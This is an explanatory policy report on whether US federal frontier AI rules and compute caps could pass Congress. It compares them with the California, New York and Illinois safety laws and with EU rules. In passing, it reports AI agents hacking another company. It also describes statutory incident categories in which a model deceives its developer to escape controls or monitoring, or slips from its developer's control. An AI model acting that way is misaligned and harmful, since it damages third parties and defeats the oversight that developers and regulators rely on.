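# Whether US Federal AI Rules and Compute Caps Are Politically Feasible, Compared with State and Foreign AI Policy

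## Three kinds of AI rule and the governments that could make them

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. US laws and bills usually define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun training such a model. Most of these laws and bills address catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

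Pressure for AI rules grew during 2026. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and in September the heads of several leading laboratories called for slower development. President Trump dismissed their calls, as the Florida radio station WLRN reports in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Whether the federal government can still pass binding rules, or will leave them to US states and foreign governments, depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

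### What each kind of rule requires

A disclosure requirement is a duty to publish information. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write a safety framework, post it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company judges whether a model has become dangerous, what it does in that case, how it guards unreleased models against theft and how it uses outside assessors. The legislature let each company set its own standards, so a developer with lax ones could meet the publishing duty, but they would be public. The statute separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

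A visibility rule requires companies to show officials, or outsiders licensed by the government, information that the public does not see. SB 53 also contains this kind of rule. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These may include models that nobody outside the company has tried. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. In theory, this secrecy lets companies give officials details that they would black out of a public document. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days.

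A compute cap sets an amount of computing work above which the law forbids training an AI system or requires permission for it. The clearest American example is still a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that the House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

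A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, while a cap is an amount that training may not exceed. The two are easy to confuse because both are written into law as a number of operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations as a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a developer whose model passes it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may continue training throughout. The Sanders–Casar bill would use the same number as a cap, so training would have to stop there.

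Some proposals use both a threshold and a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor training that uses at least 10^22 operations and ban it outright above a higher level. Others use the term "threshold" more loosely. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) define a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation of an agreement becomes possible, which is closer to a cap. Four of the eight proposed international agreements they compare would require developers to get an authority's approval before training. This is also a cap, though a softer one, because developers may not start without approval. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend one company's work. That power differs from both a threshold and a cap because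 evidence of imminent catastrophic risk would trigger it, whatever the amount of compute.

### Why the rules count compute

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). To train a model, a developer exposes it to an enormous quantity of data while a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would keep roughly half a million of those chips busy for a week.

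Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers largely because they can be applied early. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but a developer that has booked its chips can estimate the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. A law can therefore impose duties before training finishes, or even before it starts. SB 53, for example, covers any developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also gives early identification of potentially dangerous systems as the main reason legal frameworks use these thresholds, while acknowledging that they work imperfectly. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also verify how much computing a customer used without disclosing the customer's secrets.

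The cost of training compute rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, so a high enough threshold leaves universities and most start-ups unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, and expected this to remain true for some years. A regulator with a small staff could plausibly keep track of that many.

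However, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while better algorithms steadily reduced the amount needed for any given level of ability. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models as developers use more compute, but it also exempts increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. To keep up, California requires an annual review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year.

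Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter for deciding where to look, and argue that it generally should not determine on its own what a developer must do. A cap relies on compute much more heavily. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold, its developer loses time on paperwork, but if it exceeds a cap, nobody can build it. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures tied to compute as long as regulators can lift them later, so a temporary pause could arguably qualify, but a permanent limit would be much harder to reconcile with their advice.

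### Who can make the rules

Congress has the widest reach. It can pass a statute that imposes any of the three kinds of rule on companies nationwide, sets up an agency to enforce them and displaces conflicting state laws. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it unless Congress can override a veto. This process is slow, but once a statute is in place, only a later statute can change it unless a court strikes it down.

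The president can move much faster by executive order, a written directive that can carry the force of law. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide from the research service that advises Congress, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute sets a general procedure for issuing one. By custom, the White House budget office and the Justice Department first review a draft under rules that President Kennedy set in 1962, but presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. An order must, however, rest on power granted by the Constitution or delegated by Congress in a statute. During Trump's first term, a federal appeals court held unconstitutional an order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because the power to spend belongs to Congress, which had not delegated it.

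A president can normally revoke an executive order as easily as issue one, immediately and without consulting anybody, unless Congress has written the order into statute. Richards gives the example of a rule about notices on union membership. George H. W. Bush ordered it in April 1992, Clinton revoked it the following February, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

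AI policy has already gone through one such change. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which made it a visibility rule with a compute threshold. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the same threshold remains in California's statute, which no president can revoke. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump's own order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Submission is voluntary as a matter of policy at least as much as law. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

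Federal agencies make rules under powers that Congress has given them, sometimes decades earlier and for other purposes. They face more procedure than the president does, and courts can set their rules aside, but they can still act abruptly. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from public use, and the Commerce Department rescinded them before the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. In a more conventional case, Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November on a loophole through which Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

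States can regulate AI without authorization from Congress. Once a legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it, the law binds companies that do business in the state, so a California law would almost certainly cover a developer headquartered in San Francisco. Congress can displace such laws by statute, but whether the executive branch can do so alone is disputed. For a year its attempts have consisted of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the administration has no power to override state law.

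Foreign governments can also set conditions for American companies that sell or operate on their territory, but they cannot send inspectors to California on their own authority. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that wants European customers has to meet the Act's terms no matter where it trained the model.

### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, and the EU has binding rules. Congress has passed no general frontier AI statute, but a bipartisan House draft from June closely tracked the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors split that draft into separate bills. Eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which carries the safety provisions,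 went to another committee, and its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass in the outgoing Republican-controlled Congress.

On 4 December, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in the Capitol, with no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. For now, the main federal arrangement with the companies is an accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in September. It relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external safety audits. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will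 lapse in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but the president has encouraged the industry to police itself.

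## What political feasibility means and how many votes a federal law needs

Even with control of both chambers from January 2027, Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate to pass a frontier AI law. They will also need President Trump's consent, unless enough additional Republicans join them to override a veto. Whether that makes a law infeasible or only difficult depends on how "feasible" is defined.

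### What makes a rule feasible

*Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, starts from a rough definition that a state of affairs is feasible if people could bring it about. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, only make it less likely, so an outcome that breaks no hard constraint can still be more or less feasible.

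Hard constraints rarely determine whether AI bills pass, because few bills would require something impossible, such as publishing test results for a model that does not exist yet. The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto are soft constraints, because people created them and could change them. A bill can also become more or less feasible without any change to its text, as many AI bills did on election night.

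This account measures feasibility by how likely people are to succeed if they try. By that measure, a presidential signature is extremely feasible, since Trump could easily sign a bill if he tried. Critics object that this leaves out whatever stops people from trying. In legislation, unwillingness is often the entire obstacle, so it makes sense to count it as a constraint. But powerful people can then make a proposal "infeasible" simply by refusing it, whatever its merits.

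A policy can therefore be desirable, legal or popular without being feasible. Congress probably has the legal power to enact a compute cap this month, but nobody expects it to. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but Congress passed no general frontier AI law.

Political science offers a more practical way to study the soft constraints. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) uses the term veto player for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The United States has three institutional veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. In parliamentary systems, the veto players are often the parties in the governing coalition. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart. The November election did not change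 the number of veto players in Washington, but it moved the views of the House and the Senate away from the president's.

For AI rules, these ideas suggest four tests:

- Legal power: does the government have the authority to make the rule?
- Agreement: will all the veto players accept it?
- Enforcement: do officials have the staff, information and penalties to make companies comply?
- Durability: would the rule survive a lawsuit or a change of government?

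A rule can do well on one test for the same reason it does badly on another. An executive order needs less agreement than a statute but is less durable. The September accord needed no vote, but it gives officials very little to enforce.

### The vote count in the new Congress

Democrats reached 260 House seats on 3 December, after a recount in Minnesota. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) describes this as the largest majority either party has won since 1990. Republicans have 173 seats. Louisiana will fill the last two in runoffs on 12 December, and CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* describes Republicans as the favourites in both. In the Senate, Democrats and allied independents will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44.

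The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted, every Democrat supported it and Republicans won both Louisiana seats.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| Ending debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Passing the Senate | 51 of 100 | 56 | 0 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
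| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |

The House should be the easiest step. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill without any Republicans. Michele Swers, a professor of American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups can "wield a lot of influence" when a majority is narrow, but this margin is wide enough that a handful of Democrats could not block an AI bill alone.

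The Senate normally needs 60 votes for cloture, which ends debate so that a bill can come to a final vote. Any 41 senators who stick together therefore act as an additional veto player. Democrats need only four Republican votes to reach 60, or about one Republican senator in eleven. But each Democrat who votes no raises that number by one, and Democrats disagree about how far to go. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and also recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A bill mild enough to attract four Republicans might be too weak for El-Sayed or Sanders.

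Some budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules largely restrict these bills to taxes and spending. A duty to report dangerous incidents would probably not qualify, and Trump could veto a budget bill too.

Overriding a veto would require votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans and about one in six House Republicans. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act. Co-sponsorship is an imperfect guide, since members vote for many bills they don't sponsor, but an override is a much harder vote because these Republicans would have to publicly defeat their own president. A frontier AI law in the next two years therefore almost certainly needs Trump to accept it.

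### Committees and must-pass bills

A bill normally goes through a committee before the full chamber votes on it, and the committee's chair has a large say in whether it reaches that vote. Each committee has a jurisdiction, the subjects it can act on, and AI falls under the jurisdiction of many committees. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which includes the government's AI safety researchers. The Banking Committee has been questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chip sales, and the Intelligence Committee deals with threats from foreign governments.

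Several senior Democrats already have their own plans for AI rules. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants developers to report serious incidents promptly, including losses of control over AI agents. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A single law could include both plans, but the senators would first have to agree on whose committee writes it.

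Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee, a special panel to bring together the Senate's AI work. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint panel with the House. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Van Hollen would let existing committees continue with their near-term bills while the joint panel worked on proposals that cover several subjects. Van Hollen also wants faster floor votes for bills with broad bipartisan support in committee.

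Committee leaders have been unenthusiastic about these ideas. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see details first, and that Cruz said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, note that some incoming House chairs lobbied against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Jeffries had declined to rule one out. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer has not taken a position on a new committee.

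A new panel might coordinate the work, but it could also add more leaders who expect a say. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which avoids the jurisdiction problem because a caucus has no formal power over bills. The caucus can help draft bills and advise Congress after an incident, but a committee still has to take up the bills.

Schumer's previous period as majority leader suggests that poor organization can waste a lot of time. In 2023 he held nine closed-door forums on AI, which led to a report that recommended at least $32 billion in spending over three years. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data failed despite support in both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.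 Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the private format from the start, think it contributed to the failure. No law followed even though Biden's administration was asking Congress for AI policies, so the president was not the obstacle.

Legislators can avoid some of these obstacles by attaching an AI provision to a must-pass bill. Congress passes a defence authorization bill every year, and this year's includes a pay rise for service members, so few legislators want to vote against it. If negotiators add an AI provision to the final text, opponents in Congress and a president who objects to the provision have to accept it or reject the whole package.

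In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten chip export controls. By late November, supporters of tighter controls were trying to add an updated version and related measures to the defence bill, with backing from both Jeffries and the outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson. The House had passed its defence bill without comparable provisions, so the outcome depends on negotiations with the Senate.

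Attaching a provision to a larger bill works best when the provision already has powerful supporters, because negotiators can drop anything that threatens the bill. Senators can also vote to remove an unpopular provision, as they did 99 to 1 in July 2025 with a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. A safety rule could be attached to the defence bill or a spending bill, but it would still need support from the leaders who decide what stays in.

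### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

The most serious Senate effort of 2026 brought together John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had taken an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Over the summer, the market-news service Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reported that the three were close to proposing a new bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. By 10 September they seemed close again, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

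The proposal centred on a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court, Reuters reported, though senators were still discussing how far the government's power should extend.

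To enforce the duty, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). These would be fairly strong visibility rules, but how much they required in practice could have depended on the meaning of "reasonable", which was unclear. None of the reported terms limited training compute, so a company could have trained a model of any size, though it might then have been unable to release the model.

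In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, apparently even where those laws were stricter than the federal rules.

This clause made the strength of the federal standard more important. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. A stronger standard might have won her over, but she wanted independent testing, while several Republicans wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who rejected Trump's claim that AI risk was a hoax, still thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) called the bill the most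 likely vehicle for action that year but expected a difficult path because senators disagreed about how far to go.

Congress also had little time. The House planned to sit for only one week before the election, and the Senate for about three. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution ready for a vote. Even Thune wondered whether the bill would gain "any traction". On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

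Several obstacles, rather than a single veto player, stopped the proposal. The negotiators had not settled its terms, they had little time left, and Trump had signalled that he might reject the result. Trump's signal may have made the other two problems worse, since senators have less reason to make painful concessions for a bill the president might veto. This is an inference, however, and Cruz himself attributed the delay to the lack of a bipartisan agreement.

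The senators had apparently not reached an agreement by early December. WJON's *Klobuchar Balances Two Jobs And A Shutdown Deadline* reports that Klobuchar was working on AI legislation at the end of November. Democrats will lose their main negotiator when she leaves the Senate to become governor of Minnesota on 4 January, though CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* suggests they will keep the seat. Cruz will lose the Commerce chair, which would normally pass to Cantwell, but he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

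Republicans control which bills reach the Senate floor until January, when Democrats take the majority. Democrats can then bring up a stronger bill and look for any four Republicans to support it, with or without Cruz. Josh Hawley of Missouri is one candidate, because he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Thune and Cruz would be more valuable partners, since it would be easier for Trump to sign a bill the Republican leader supports.

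### Whether Trump would sign

Trump's position has shifted since September, though not consistently in one direction. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Trump described the danger as a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI as a "sick conspiracy". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Reuters took this as a sign that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules. Two weeks later Trump signed the accord with the companies, and so at least accepted that someone should check their work.

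In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* soon after the election, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* also reports his condition that regulation must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He did not say which guardrails he would accept. On 4 December the Associated Press still described him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry.

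These statements are weak evidence about whether Trump would sign a bill, because he was not responding to a finished one. A president can dismiss regulation in general and later sign a particular law that offers something in return. The November interview makes a flat refusal less certain than it looked in September. The condition about China is probably more informative than the word "guardrails", because it suggests which rules Trump would resist. Requiring developers to report incidents would barely slow them down, but a compute cap would slow development on purpose, and Trump could say that it failed the condition unless China accepted a similar limit.

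A bill also becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. A president could use this to let a popular measure through without endorsing it. If Congress has adjourned and the president cannot return the bill, it dies unless the president signs it, and Congress cannot override. A frontier AI bill passed in the last days of the outgoing Congress could die this way.

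### Deadlock or bargain

Divided government could block a law. Democrats can pass ambitious bills in the House, but they lack the Republican votes to override a veto, and Trump has little obvious reason to hand them a victory. AI also has to compete for time with the cost of living, health care and investigations of the administration, which House Democrats plan to focus on in their first 100 days, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Schumer's office has promised to make AI a top priority too, but that doesn't settle what a bill should contain. Some Democrats might also rather campaign in 2028 on a strong bill that Trump vetoed than on a weak one he signed.

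The case for a bargain is that neither party can pass a law alone, so each has to offer the other something. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. Trump praised its Democratic sponsors by name and signed it on 3 December. Under the law, new data centres must have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own power supply, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Trump accepted this new requirement on the AI industry as part of a package that also made data centres easier to build.

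The permitting law is good evidence that Trump will make deals with Democrats, but weaker evidence that he would make one on frontier safety. The law gave him faster construction, which he had long wanted, and the Associated Press called it a rare example of such cooperation. A safety bill would need to offer him something comparable, most obviously an override of state AI laws, which the administration wants. Yet Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would displace only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author. The House majority is large enough to pass the bill without his vote. In the Senate, losing a Republican co-author could make it harder to find the four necessary votes.

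Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats build on the White House's legislative framework from March, which covers child safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and AI education. A bill on those subjects might also include a safety provision, as the permitting law included an electricity rule, though Daniels doubts that Democrats could easily match the framework and also satisfy their voters. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because new state laws are putting pressure on Washington.

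A bargain looks plausible for disclosure requirements and modest visibility rules, especially if Thune or Cruz supports them, but much less likely for a compute cap. Johnson, who will have a smaller House caucus if he stays on as Republican leader, has rejected any moratorium on AI development, citing competition with China. Trump's condition also weighs against a cap. Sanders and Casar would need to change Trump's mind or find 41 Republicans across the two chambers willing to override his veto.

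## Disclosure requirements and the state laws that impose them

While Congress negotiated, three states enacted disclosure requirements for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws use the threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in how soon a company must report an incident, which officials receive the report, and whether an outsider checks the company's work.

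### How SB 53 works

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. The count of training operations includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial training, so a company can cross the compute threshold by continuing to train a model it already has.

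The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover, though no official approves the contents. Besides describing its danger tests, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors, a company must explain how it draws on national and international standards, reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, responds to incidents and ensures that its staff follow the framework. It must also address the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

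A company must publish a second document, the transparency report, when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish alongside a model. If it never releases the model to anyone else, it does not have to publish a transparency report, and officials would learn of the risks only through the confidential summaries of internal use.

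Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, which would let an investigator check later whether a redaction was justified.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it first appears. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

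- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

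Serious events can meet none of the four tests. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for instance, would probably have counted only if it had caused catastrophic harm or if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the fourth test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

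Developers ordinarily have 15 days to report an incident, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Whistleblowers are another source of information. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

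But "covered employee" means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments that weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

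Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller companies must report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

### How New York and Illinois differ

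According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment negotiated with legislators. The amendment replaced the original provisions with a text close to California's.

Illinois enacted SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Sources disagree about the bill number because the legislature had two similar bills before it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July.

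SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is a separate proposal. It would also regulate chatbots that children use, and it would allow 15 days for incident reports, compared with 72 hours under the enacted law. It is much stricter in one respect, because it would ban large developers from using or releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and the enacted law has no such ban.

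| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
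| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First official incident summary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's most distinctive choice is its regulator, a new office that will sit inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, and they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also lets the office write rules and consider further reporting or publication duties, so New York could tighten its requirements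 without a new statute. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53. New York also requires frameworks to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that does not appear in the California text.

Illinois copied much of this, including the registration and the fees, and added an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and publication duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

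Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors often know little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits or enough independence from the companies being audited.

Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California. Its AI act uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee as California's, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation in good faith.

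Under all three laws, the state can designate a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and a company that follows that standard then satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, a condition the largely voluntary September accord is unlikely to meet.

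Other states have moved more cautiously. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia legislators dropped a plan to license independent verifiers, and SB 384 now requires a study of independent verification instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

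California's SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, required audits, but its author, Scott Wiener, left that requirement out of the later bill. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return under the state's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed two audit laws that September. One creates a framework for independent audits that can test whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other sets up a registry of auditors with independence standards, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

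### What one company would owe

Suppose a company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and does business in all three states. On 1 February 2027 it begins its first training run above 10^26 operations. The company becomes a large frontier developer that day, before the model is finished.

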